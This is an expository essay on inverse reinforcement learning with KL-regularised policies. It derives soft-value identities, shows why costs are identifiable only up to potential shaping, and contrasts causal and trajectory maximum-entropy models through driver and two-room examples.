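# Inferring costs and constraints from policies that are optimal under KL regularisation

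## What it means to infer a cost from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody specifies a cost (or its negative, a reward), and an algorithm searches for behaviour that keeps the cost low. The inverse problem arises wherever people can observe an agent's decisions but not its motives, whether the agent is a commuter, a doctor, a worm or a computer program. One version is much easier to solve than the others. In this version, the agent has a default way of acting and is penalised for departing from it, with the departure measured by the KL divergence. The best policy for such an agent has a formula, which can be rearranged with simple algebra to give costs in terms of behaviour.

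A driver passes a petrol station on the way home every evening. The *state* s is the level of the tank, which is full, low or empty. When it is empty, the car is stuck at the roadside. The *actions* a are to stop for petrol or to drive on. The *transition law* gives the probabilities of tomorrow's state, given today's state and action. For instance, driving on with a low tank carries some chance of an empty one. The *cost* c(s,a) measures how much the driver minds, here in minutes. It is ten for the detour to the pump and perhaps ninety for waiting at the roadside. A *policy* π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. It can be deterministic, such as "stop whenever the tank is low", or random, such as "stop on three low evenings out of four".

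Tonight's choice has consequences later in the week, so costs have to be added up over time. A *discount factor* γ, somewhere between zero and one, shrinks a cost for every step of delay. The *pure cost value* of a policy from state s is then the expected discounted total

E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

where the policy supplies the actions and the transition law supplies the states. In the ordinary forward problem the agent looks for the policy with the lowest value, and some deterministic policy always attains it.

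### The ordinary inverse problem

An observer knows the states, the actions, the transition law, the discount factor and the policy, but not the cost. The observer wants to find which costs would make that policy optimal.

Many different costs can make the same behaviour optimal. If the cost is the same number everywhere, every policy has the same value, so any behaviour is optimal. Ruling out constant costs barely helps. Suppose the driver always stops for fuel when the tank is low. We can assign zero cost to the action the driver takes in each state and any positive costs to the other actions. The observed policy is then the only optimal one, whichever positive costs we choose. Passing the pump might be worse than stopping by one minute or by a thousand. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a similar construction. A deterministic optimal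 policy shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much, so inferring the cost from it is ill-posed because the data do not determine the answer.

*An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1963) starts from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, looks for the criterion that the policy optimises, and finds it in some simple cases. A year later, Kalman asked for *all* the criteria under which a given control law is optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. In that setting, a stable control law is optimal for some cost only if its "return difference", a measure of how strongly feedback suppresses variations in the system's components, is at least one in absolute value at every frequency. Some control laws fail this test, so they are optimal for no cost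 in the class. If costs are unrestricted, no such test exists, because every control law is optimal under a constant cost.

Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Thomas Sargent, for example, studied how to recover the terms of a firm's problem from its changing demand for labour. Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and recognised that it was ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and named the size of that set ("degeneracy") as the key issue. They proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from its competitors, which linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find efficiently. This heuristic is sensible,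 but the observed behaviour does not support the choice. A driver who is nearly indifferent between stopping and driving on produces the same record as one who dreads stopping, and the heuristic favours the reward with the strong aversion in both cases.

### Paying to depart from a reference policy

Costs would be easier to infer if behaviour varied with how much better one action is than another. In the KL-regularised model it does, because the agent's objective also includes a penalty for diverging from a reference policy.

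Start with a *reference policy* π0(a|s), the behaviour the agent would follow if all costs were equal. It might be a habit, or plain indifference between the options. The *KL divergence* of the agent's policy from the reference in state s is

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ),

the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken under the agent's own policy. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. The *temperature* β is the price per unit of divergence. The agent minimises

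E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ,aₜ) + β KL(π‖π0 in state sₜ) ) ],

and the lowest attainable total from state s is the *soft value* V(s). The *soft action value* Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[V(s')] is the total for taking action a now and behaving optimally from the next state s' onwards. When the reference is uniform over the actions, the KL divergence equals a constant minus the entropy of the policy (its randomness, in the information-theoretic sense), so the agent in effect gets a discount for being unpredictable. Much of the literature treats only this special case, under the name of entropy regularisation.

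The optimal policy is random and unique. In each state, the agent chooses probabilities to minimise Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a) + β KL(π‖π0). The first term is linear in the probabilities, so on its own it would put all the probability on the action with the lowest Q, and if two actions tied for lowest, any mixture of them would be equally good. The KL term is strictly convex, so the sum has exactly one minimum. That minimum gives positive probability to every action the reference policy allows, because the logarithm is infinitely steep at zero, and giving an unused action a small enough probability therefore reduces the KL term by more than it raises the expected cost. The action values are also unique, because each round of recomputing them shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by at least a factor of γ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this for the entropy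 case.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example of tied actions. A language model is rewarded only for answers that a checker marks correct. Without a KL penalty, giving the same correct answer every time scores as well as spreading probability over all the correct answers. With the penalty, there is a single optimum, which approaches the reference distribution restricted to correct answers as the temperature β goes to zero. A low temperature therefore makes behaviour nearly deterministic only where one action is strictly best. Where several actions tie for best, the agent chooses among them in the same proportions as the reference.

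At the lowest point, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot improve matters. Writing that condition out for two actions a and b gives

log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = log( π0(a|s)/π0(b|s) ) + ( Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) )/β.

Under KL regularisation, if β and the reference are known, how often the driver stops reveals how much worse driving on is, which the ordinary problem hid. Suppose that driving on with a low tank is four minutes worse than stopping, counting all later consequences, that β is four minutes, and that the reference policy stops half the time. The odds of stopping are then e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, so the driver stops on 73% of evenings when the tank is low. This mixture minimises the driver's total cost. If stopping counts as zero delay, the mixture has an expected delay of about 1.1 minutes and a KL penalty of 0.4, for a total of 1.5. Always stopping would have a KL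 penalty of 2.8, and following the reference would have an expected delay of 2.0. If driving on were eight minutes worse, the driver would stop on 88% of these evenings.

The worse an action is, the less its frequency reveals about its exact cost. At a margin of forty minutes the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and no realistic record of evenings could distinguish that from a margin of fifty. The frequencies also depend on the reference. If the driver's habit had been to stop one evening in five, the same four-minute margin would produce stops on only 40% of evenings, and an observer who assumed a coin toss would wrongly conclude that the driver preferred to drive on. If an action has zero probability under the reference, taking it would incur an infinite KL penalty, so the agent never takes it, however low its cost. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about language models.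 An action may therefore be missing because the reference gives it little or no probability, because its cost is high or because it is prohibited, and inferring constraints involves telling these apart.

### Reasons to believe the model

The formula is convenient, which is no reason to think that anyone behaves this way. There are three better ones.

A KL cost can represent the effort of deciding. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive from axioms an agent that trades expected utility against the cost of processing information. In the limit where that cost is zero, the agent is an ordinary utility maximiser. The reference policy describes what the agent does before it deliberates, and β determines how costly deliberation is. The agent need not calculate this trade-off. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic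 Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes an agent that has to stop planning early and whose choices look to an outsider as if it were optimising the combined objective. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) uses the same cost in neuroscience to model cognitive control. The choice of KL is open to dispute, though. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) accepts that a non-uniform reference can capture habits and biases, but it points out that KL can produce infinite divergences and uses a Wasserstein distance instead.

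Economists arrived at the same choice probabilities through discrete-choice models, in which the agent does not randomise. Each evening the driver picks the action with the lowest total cost, which includes the effect of passing circumstances, such as rain or a phone call, that the observer never sees. If these hidden shocks are independent across actions and evenings and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the observer sees exactly the choice frequencies of an entropy-regularised agent. Kang proves this and concludes that an observer cannot distinguish the two models from records of states and actions. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) uses the equivalence to treat the two research traditions as one estimation problem. For the driver, a temperature of four minutes corresponds to shocks with a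 standard deviation of about five minutes.

I find it useful to read this in both directions.

An observer can use the model without believing that drivers face an information cost, and a good fit is no evidence that they do. The match also depends on the shocks having a Gumbel distribution. Shocks with another distribution, or shocks that persist from one evening to the next, would generally produce different frequencies, and an observer using the formula would then misjudge the margins.

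In the training of language models, engineers write the KL penalty into the objective. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write that the penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting in its language, exploiting flaws in the reward, and forgetting what it could do before. Here the observer may know the reference and the temperature exactly, which is never true of a driver. But the trained model may not be optimal for the stated objective. Shah and colleagues examined four common ways of implementing the penalty and found that only one gives an unbiased gradient, meaning that its updates follow the intended objective on average. In another, the penalty's average contribution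 to the update is zero. Dymetman notes that some recent training recipes drop the penalty altogether.

### Copying, explaining and predicting

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the cost for.

An engineer who wants a car to drive like an expert on the same roads needs only the expert's policy, not a cost. The engineer can estimate that policy by counting, because the share of visits to a state on which the expert took a given action converges to π(a|s) as the record grows. A KL-regularised expert makes this easier because it tries every action the reference policy allows. A cost can still be useful for copying, as a compact way to fill in the policy at states the expert seldom visited, but any cost that yields the right policy will do.

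Explaining behaviour requires more than finding a cost that fits it, because a fit shows only that the behaviour *could* have come from that cost. Suppose a health economist wants to know how doctors weigh risks against benefits. Two costs that produce the same prescriptions can contain quite different weights, so the economist needs assumptions or further observations to choose between them.

Choosing the wrong reward does damage when it is used to predict behaviour after a change in circumstances. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 against forecasting models that extrapolated from past behaviour to judge new government policies. He argued that people's decision rules respond to their circumstances, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Cao and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting the specific reward an agent faces,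 rather than any reward that fits its behaviour.

The driver example shows how the damage arises even when we know the reference, the temperature and the choice frequencies perfectly. From those frequencies we can infer that driving on with a low tank is four minutes worse than stopping, but not when that cost is incurred. The driver may hate the warning light, which is a cost incurred tonight, or may not mind the light but fear being stranded, which is a cost incurred later and only with some probability. Both explanations fit every recorded evening. If the car is then given a reserve tank that makes running dry impossible but leaves the light as it was, a driver who hates the light will keep stopping about as often as before, while a driver who feared being stranded will start to drive on.

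## Identities linking the policy, the partition function and the value

To split the driver's four-minute margin into tonight's cost and later costs, an observer has to know how good each future state is for the driver. The relations between these quantities all follow from the algebra of a single decision.

### A single decision

Suppose the agent chooses only once, and action a has total cost Q(a). Define the *partition function* Z, a weighted average of exponentiated costs, and two quantities built from it:

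Z = Σₐ π0(a) exp(−Q(a)/β)

V = −β log Z

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(−Q(a)/β) / Z = π0(a) exp( (V − Q(a))/β ).

So far V and π* are only definitions. Taking logarithms in the last line gives Q(a) = V − β log(π*(a)/π0(a)). Now average both sides over any distribution m, and write log(π*/π0) as log(m/π0) − log(m/π*). The terms rearrange to

Σₐ m(a)Q(a) + β KL(m‖π0) = V + β KL(m‖π*).

The left side is the agent's total cost, including the KL penalty, when it chooses according to m. On the right side, only the KL term depends on m, and it is zero when m equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique optimal policy, and V is the lowest attainable total cost. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) calls this identity the Gibbs variational principle.

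The identity also gives exactly how much any other policy's total exceeds the minimum. The driver's lowest total, V, is 1.52 minutes. Always stopping adds 1.25 minutes, which is four times the KL divergence of that policy from the optimal one, which stops with probability 73%.

Setting m = π0 gives V = Σₐ π0(a)Q(a) + β KL(π0‖π*), which expresses the logarithm of the partition function in terms of an average and a divergence, without averaging exponentials. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses this formula to train language-model agents. Computing Z directly would require a score for every possible response to a prompt, so Zhang instead uses the average score under the reference policy plus a KL term, with the model being trained in place of the unknown π*.

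### Many decisions, forwards and backwards

When the agent will choose again, the soft action value Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[V(s')] takes the place of Q(a). This is the Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming. It reduces everything after tonight to one number attached to each action, so the single-decision result holds in every state:

V(s) = −β log Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(−Q(s,a)/β)

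π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( (V(s) − Q(s,a))/β ).

These equations define V in terms of itself. Soft value iteration solves them by starting from any guess for V, computing Q from it, computing a new V from that Q, and repeating until V converges. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is ordinary value iteration with a soft optimum over actions in place of a hard one. For costs, the soft minimum lies between the smallest Q and the average Q under the reference policy.

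The price of a mistake carries over as well. Let V_π(s) be the total, KL charges included, for an agent that follows some other policy π. Apply the single-decision identity in each state the agent visits and add up the results with discounting. The V terms cancel between one step and the next, which leaves

V_π(s) − V(s) = β E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ KL(π‖π* in state sₜ) ].

A policy therefore has a lower value than π* only to the extent that it differs from π* in states the agent reaches when following it.

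To run the calculation backwards, take the logarithm of the formula for π* and replace Q by its two parts:

c(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − β log( π*(a|s)/π0(a|s) ).

The rest of the subject depends on this inversion. Cao and colleagues prove it for entropy regularisation, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves it in a few lines by substituting the formula into the two soft Bellman equations and checking that they hold.

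Papers on entropy regularisation write log π where the formula above has log(π/π0). With k actions and a uniform reference, this lowers the soft value of the same cost by β log k/(1−γ) in every state, which is 6.9 for two actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The policy and the inferred cost do not change, as long as the value and the logarithm follow the same convention.

### The advantage, without the transition law

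Moving V(s) to the other side of the policy formula gives

−β log( π*(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right side is the soft *advantage* of action a, which is how much the agent's total would differ from V(s) if it took a now and behaved optimally afterwards. For costs, a negative advantage is good. An observer who knows the policy, the reference and the temperature can compute the advantage exactly, without knowing the transition law, the discount factor or the soft value.

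For the driver with a low tank, the advantage is −1.52 minutes for stopping and 2.48 minutes for driving on. The average of these, weighted by how often the driver does each, is −0.44 minutes rather than zero. The 0.44-minute difference is the KL penalty for tonight's choice, which V includes and Q leaves out. An action has a negative advantage exactly when the agent takes it more often than the reference policy would.

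The advantage alone does not determine whether a cost falls now or later. To find tonight's cost, the observer has to subtract the discounted value of tomorrow's state, which requires both the transition law and V. Suppose the driver's discounted future is 14 minutes worse after driving on than after stopping. Stopping is only four minutes better overall, so driving on must save ten minutes tonight, the length of the detour. In this case, the driver fears being stranded. If the future is instead equally good either way, driving on must be four minutes worse than the detour tonight, so the warning light by itself is as bad as a 14-minute delay.

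It is easy to mistake the advantage for the cost, and some algorithms return the advantage by construction. Gleave and Toyer show this for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's actions from a learner's. The classifier computes exp f/(exp f + π), where π is the learner's policy and f is a function meant to become the reward. Once the learner imitates the expert perfectly, the optimal classifier outputs one half everywhere, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's policy. If f may be any function of state and action, the method therefore recovers the advantage, and recovering a reward requires restricting f.

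In a problem with one decision, V is one unknown number per starting state, so the advantage is the cost up to a constant for each starting state. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use this for language models by treating the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action. The model is then optimal for the reward β log(π/π0), and it stays optimal if any constant is added for each prompt. If each token is treated as an action instead, the advantage also depends on the values of later states.

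The advantage can itself serve as the cost. This *log-ratio cost* is c(s,a) = −β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)). If V is zero everywhere, then Q = c and Z(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) · π(a|s)/π0(a|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) = 1, so V(s) = −β log 1 = 0, as assumed. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same observation in its proofs. Every state has the same soft value under this cost, so an agent makes the same choices whether it looks ahead or considers only the present step. Many other costs also fit the policy, because V can be any function of the state.

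### Soft value and pure cost value

The soft value adds together two things that an observer might want to keep apart. Write W(s) for the pure cost value of the optimal policy and D(s) for its expected discounted KL divergence from the reference. Then V = W + βD. W solves its own Bellman equation, which contains no logarithms:

W(s) = Σₐ π*(a|s) ( c(s,a) + γE[W(s')] ).

The inversion formula requires V. If an economist instead inserted W, measured for instance by averaging the delays that drivers accumulate over the following weeks, the inferred cost would be wrong by −β(D(s) − γE[D(s')]). The drivers' behaviour would not reveal the error, because the mistaken cost makes the same policy optimal. The error reduces to a harmless constant only when the KL charges are the same in every state.

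A derivative connects V and W. Multiply the cost by a number θ and see how the soft value responds. Differentiating V = −β log Z gives

dV(s)/dθ = Σₐ π*(a|s) dQ(s,a)/dθ,

because the derivative of the logarithm reproduces exactly the optimal probabilities as weights. Differentiating Q = θc + γE[V(s')] gives dQ/dθ = c + γE[dV(s')/dθ]. Together these are the Bellman equation for W. Hence

dV(s)/dθ = W(s),

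where W is the expected discounted total of c under the policy that is optimal at the current θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for very general state and action spaces, and Gleave and Toyer derive it step by step for finite ones.

The agent adjusts its policy when θ rises, but this change drops out because, near the optimum, a small adjustment alters the total only through a KL divergence, which grows with the square of the adjustment. For the driver, raising θ from 1 to 1.01 raises V by 0.0107 minutes, close to 0.01 times the expected delay of 1.08.

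The same argument with β in place of θ gives dV/dβ = D. We can therefore split the soft value into its parts by differentiating it: V = θ dV/dθ + β dV/dβ.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compute the second derivative for finite problems without discounting. In terms of costs, it is minus 1/β times the expected square of the summed advantages, measured in cost alone. It is never positive, so the expected total of c never increases as θ rises. If a driver put 10% more weight on delay, the expected delay would fall by about 0.08 minutes.

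These derivatives make it practical to fit a cost to data. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of detour and minutes at the roadside, the derivative of V with respect to each weight is the expected discounted total of that feature. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, show that the gradient for fitting the weights is the difference between the observed and predicted totals, so the fit is complete when the two agree.

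### Low and high temperatures

As β falls towards zero, V approaches the value of the ordinary problem. With a uniform reference over k actions, the KL divergence in any state is at most log k, so V exceeds the ordinary optimum by at most β log k/(1−γ). Liu notes that people who use the KL penalty only as a computational aid have to make β roughly ε(1−γ)/log k to come within ε of the ordinary optimum, and that with β this small, the penalty no longer reduces the number of samples they need.

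As β grows, the policy approaches the reference and V approaches the expected cost of following it. For a single decision at a high temperature,

V ≈ (mean of Q) − (variance of Q)/(2β),

with the mean and variance taken under the reference. The approximation is good even at the driver's four minutes, where it gives 1.50 against the exact 1.52. Over many decisions, with every cost between zero and one, Liu proves that following the reference forever costs at most 1/(8β(1−γ)³) more than the optimum.

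The inversion is unreliable when the temperature β is very low or very high. At a very low temperature, the worse actions are too rare for an observer to measure their frequencies. At a very high temperature, all action frequencies are close to those of the reference policy, and the inversion multiplies every small error in them by a large β.

### Probabilities of whole trajectories

In one class of problems we can skip the step-by-step calculation. Suppose that each action leads to a known next state, that there is no discounting, and that the task ends after finitely many steps with nothing left to pay. Since exp(−V(s)/β) = Z(s), the soft Bellman equation becomes

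Z(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(−c(s,a)/β) Z(s').

Replace Z(s') by its own formula, and go on until the end of the task. The product of exponentials becomes the exponential of the summed costs, and the sum runs over every trajectory that the reference policy can produce. With C for the total cost of a trajectory,

exp(−V(s₀)/β) = E_π0[ exp(−C/β) ].

The intermediate V terms cancel in the same way when we multiply the optimal probabilities along a trajectory. If the trajectory has total cost C, its probability under the optimal policy is exp((V(s₀) − C)/β) times its probability under the reference. Suppose an agent makes two binary choices, and the four possible sequences have total costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, V(s₀) is 0.95 and the optimal agent produces the four sequences with probabilities 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

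One can therefore estimate V without dynamic programming, by running the reference policy many times and recording the totals. *PITA* (2025), a paper on steering language models as they generate text, notes this form of the soft value. Text generation fits the assumptions because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. Zhang points out that an agent that calls outside tools fits them only if the history determines the tools' outputs.

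The pattern doesn't hold with discounting, because the next state's partition function is then raised to the power γ. Gleave and Toyer keep the formula by raising the probability of each later action to a matching power, but the results no longer form a probability distribution.

### When outcomes are partly luck

Random transitions cause a more serious failure. The Bellman equation averages the next state's soft value, and the exponential comes afterwards. The trajectory formula exponentiates first and averages the results, so in place of E[V(s')] it has −β log E[exp(−V(s')/β)]. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The exponential is convex, so

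−β log E[ exp(−V(s')/β) ] ≤ E[V(s')],

with equality only if every possible next state has the same soft value. The trajectory formula makes gambles look cheaper than they are.

The error can reverse a prediction. Suppose β = 1, the reference is uniform, and the agent chooses between a safe action that costs 2 and a risky one that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, or 5 on average. The causal model, which follows the Bellman equation, gives the actions weights of e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁵ = 0.0067, and so predicts the risky choice 5% of the time. The trajectory model gives the risky action a weight of (e⁰ + e⁻¹⁰)/2 = 0.500 and predicts it 79% of the time. This weight is the same as that of an action with a certain cost of log 2 = 0.69. Raising the bad outcome from 10 to 1,000 would hardly change the trajectory model's prediction.

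The trajectory model also misrepresents the coin flip, assigning a probability of 79% to the trajectory in which the agent gambles and incurs no cost. Even an agent that always gambled would avoid the cost only half the time. Gleave and Toyer describe the mistake as letting the agent incur a "log cost" to choose its preferred outcome. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal chance to a reward of 1 or a loss of 100, and the trajectory model can favour this shortcut over a longer path that is certain to reach the reward.

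In the inverse problem, using the wrong model leads to the wrong inferred cost. Suppose that an observer fits the trajectory model to an agent of the causal kind, which gambles 5% of the time. If the good outcome has zero cost, the trajectory model never predicts gambling less than 79% of the time, however high the cost of the bad outcome. An observer who knows the costs of the safe action and the bad outcome can therefore fit the data only by inferring that the *good* outcome has a cost of 4.3. Conversely, if an agent followed the trajectory model and gambled 79% of the time, an observer using the causal model would infer that the bad outcome has a cost of only 1.4.

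We can see where the error enters by adding up the inversion formula along one trajectory of a finite, undiscounted problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the result for rewards. For costs it reads

C = V(s₀) − β Σₜ log( π*(aₜ|sₜ)/π0(aₜ|sₜ) ) + Σₜ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)] ),

where each expectation is over the next state, given the present state and action. The first sum depends on the agent's choices. The second is luck, the amount by which each new state turned out worse than expected. For someone who takes the gamble, V(s₀) is 2.64, the choice adds 2.36, and luck adds or subtracts 5, for a total of 10 or 0. The trajectory formula omits the luck term and so credits the agent's choices with whatever the coin did. Under deterministic transitions the term is zero, and the two models agree.

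The two models come from two stages in the field's history. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a globally normalised distribution, with one normaliser for all sequences of decisions. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the observed data. When the principle is applied to whole trajectories, this entropy includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's share "bonus entropy", which favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

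Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced this quantity with the *causal entropy*, which measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened up to that point. The agent cannot know how the coin will land, so the outcome must not influence the probability of gambling. The solution is recursive and averages the logarithm of the partition function over next states, exactly as in the soft Bellman equation. When transitions are random, the earlier approach in effect takes the logarithm of an average instead.

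Cao and colleagues object to the trajectory law for a different reason, because they read it as assuming a myopic agent, whose policy at each step is proportional to the exponentiated immediate reward. I think that is right only if the same normaliser must apply to every starting state and trajectory length. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the normaliser depends on the starting state, and with deterministic transitions the law then describes an agent that plans ahead.

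*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains the same failure in terms of Bayesian inference. If we condition on the agent having done well, we learn about its luck as well as its choices, so the resulting policy is too optimistic. Holding the transition law fixed and optimising over the policy alone corrects this and leads back to the causal model.

Liu adds a statistical reason to prefer the causal model. The number of samples needed to learn the trajectory model's policy can grow exponentially with 1/(β(1−γ)), whereas polynomially many are enough for the causal policy. In a small simulated problem with a rare, large reward, eight samples of each state and action brought the causal policy's error below 0.1. The trajectory model needed on the order of 22,000 when the temperature was at its lowest simulated value relative to the horizon.

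Under uncertainty, the trajectory formula is still correct for agents that are risk-seeking in this particular way. It is also exact in linearly solvable problems, where the agent chooses the transition probabilities directly and incurs a KL penalty for changing them.

### Two rooms

A smaller example than the driver's is useful for testing what can be inferred. An agent lives in two rooms, L and R. At each step it can stay or move, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. An observer finds that the agent heads for R with probability 0.8 from either room, moving if it is in L and staying if it is in R. The log-ratio costs are −log(0.8/0.5) = −0.470 for heading to R and −log(0.2/0.5) = 0.916 for heading to L.

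| Room | Action | Leads to | Probability | Log-ratio cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | L | 0.2 | 0.916 |
| L | move | R | 0.8 | −0.470 |
| R | stay | R | 0.8 | −0.470 |
| R | move | L | 0.2 | 0.916 |

If these are the agent's real costs, the soft value is zero in both rooms, because half of e^0.470 plus half of e^−0.916 is 1. The pure cost value is −1.93, because the average cost per step is 0.8 × (−0.470) + 0.2 × 0.916 = −0.193 and discounting multiplies a constant stream by ten. The discounted KL penalties add up to +1.93, so the two sum to zero.

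The other identities are easy to check here. Multiplying both costs by θ changes the soft value of either room to −10 log((1.6^θ + 0.4^θ)/2), whose slope at θ = 1 is −1.93, the pure cost value. At θ = 2 the odds of heading for R rise from 4:1 to 16:1. Under the original costs, an agent that followed the reference policy would diverge from the optimal policy by 0.223 at each step, so its total would be 2.23 higher than the optimal policy's.

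The two costs differ by log 4, about 1.386, and the observed odds determine this difference between the advantages of the two actions. The log-ratio cost penalises the agent for heading towards L, whichever room it starts from. A cost on the time spent in L could produce exactly the same behaviour.

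## All the costs that fit one observed policy

The inversion formula turns a policy and a value function into a cost, but the observer has only the policy. Every value function gives a cost that fits the observed policy.

### One cost for each value function

Suppose the observer knows the reference policy, the temperature, the discount factor and the transition law, and sees a policy π that gives positive probability to every action the reference allows. Cao and colleagues prove that for every function v of the state, exactly one cost makes π optimal and has v as its soft value. They work with rewards and a uniform reference. For costs and a general reference, the formula is

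c_v(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s')] − β log( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ).

No other cost can do the job, because the inversion formula gives this one as soon as π and v are fixed. It remains to show that an agent with cost c_v really has the soft value v. Call its soft value V, and let d(s) = V(s) − v(s). Put c_v into the soft Bellman equation, V(s) = −β log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(−(c_v(s,a) + γE[V(s')])/β). The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

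exp(−d(s)/β) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(−γE[d(s')]/β).

At the state where d takes its largest value, D, the right side is an average of terms that are all at least exp(−γD/β), so exp(−D/β) ≥ exp(−γD/β). Then D ≤ γD, and since γ is below one, D cannot be positive. The same comparison at the state where d is smallest shows that the smallest value cannot be negative. So d is zero everywhere and V = v. The soft action value is then v(s) − β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)), and substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives π.

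With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown costs. The policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for the value of each state. One of these only shifts all the costs equally, since adding b to every value adds (1−γ)b to every cost.

In the two rooms there are four costs, two observed numbers and two free values. Write x for v(L) and y for v(R). The compatible costs are

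c(L, stay) = 0.1x + 0.916

c(L, move) = x − 0.9y − 0.470

c(R, stay) = 0.1y − 0.470

c(R, move) = y − 0.9x + 0.916.

Setting x and y to zero gives the log-ratio cost. With x = 6.24 and y = 4.70, the cost is 1.54 for every step the agent begins in L, whatever it does there, and zero for every step it begins in R. With x = −9.16 and y = 4.70, staying in either room has zero cost, moving from L to R has a cost of −13.86, and moving back has a cost of 13.86. Under all three costs, the agent's next room is R with probability 0.8, whichever room it is in.

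The theorem also means that no single policy can refute the model. Someone who picks actions by rolling a loaded die has no cost in mind, but some costs would make their policy optimal, as long as every action the reference allows has some chance of coming up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the decision model is wrong, the implied reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

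### Potential shaping

Subtract the compatible cost for one value function from the compatible cost for another. The logarithms cancel, and what remains is

h(s) − γE[h(s')],

where h is the difference between the two value functions. Adding a term of this form to a cost is called *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. The compatible costs are therefore the log-ratio cost plus every possible shaping term.

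Shaping does not change behaviour because its effects cancel over time. The first step adds h(s₀) to the discounted cost and subtracts γh(s₁) in expectation, the next adds γh(s₁) and subtracts γ²h(s₂), and so on. Only h(s₀) remains in the sum, and it depends on the starting state, which the agent's actions do not affect.

The idea comes from engineers who wanted to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward without changing the agent's final behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that hints built from a potential are safe and traced some well-known bugs to other kinds of hints. They also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. This result applies to unregularised agents when the environment is not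 specified in advance. If the environment is fixed, many other changes are safe for such an agent, as in the earlier example of the driver who always stops for fuel.

Cao and colleagues point out that shaping describes all the rewards behind a given policy in the regularised problem, but not in the unregularised problem with a fixed transition law. Under the KL penalty, even multiplying the cost by a positive number can be detected from behaviour, provided that β is known.

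Economists proved this result first. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities, under the same transition law and discount factor, can differ only by a potential that depends on the state. Their discrete-choice models give the same probabilities as entropy regularisation, so their theorem has the same content as the later one.

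These proofs do not cover states that the agent never enters, where there is no behaviour to observe. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour resolve this case for tasks of fixed length with very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. They show that two costs produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by a shaping term plus any change on state-action pairs that have probability zero. These pairs do not depend on the cost, because with bounded costs a regularised agent gives every allowed action some probability, so all such agents can reach the same states.

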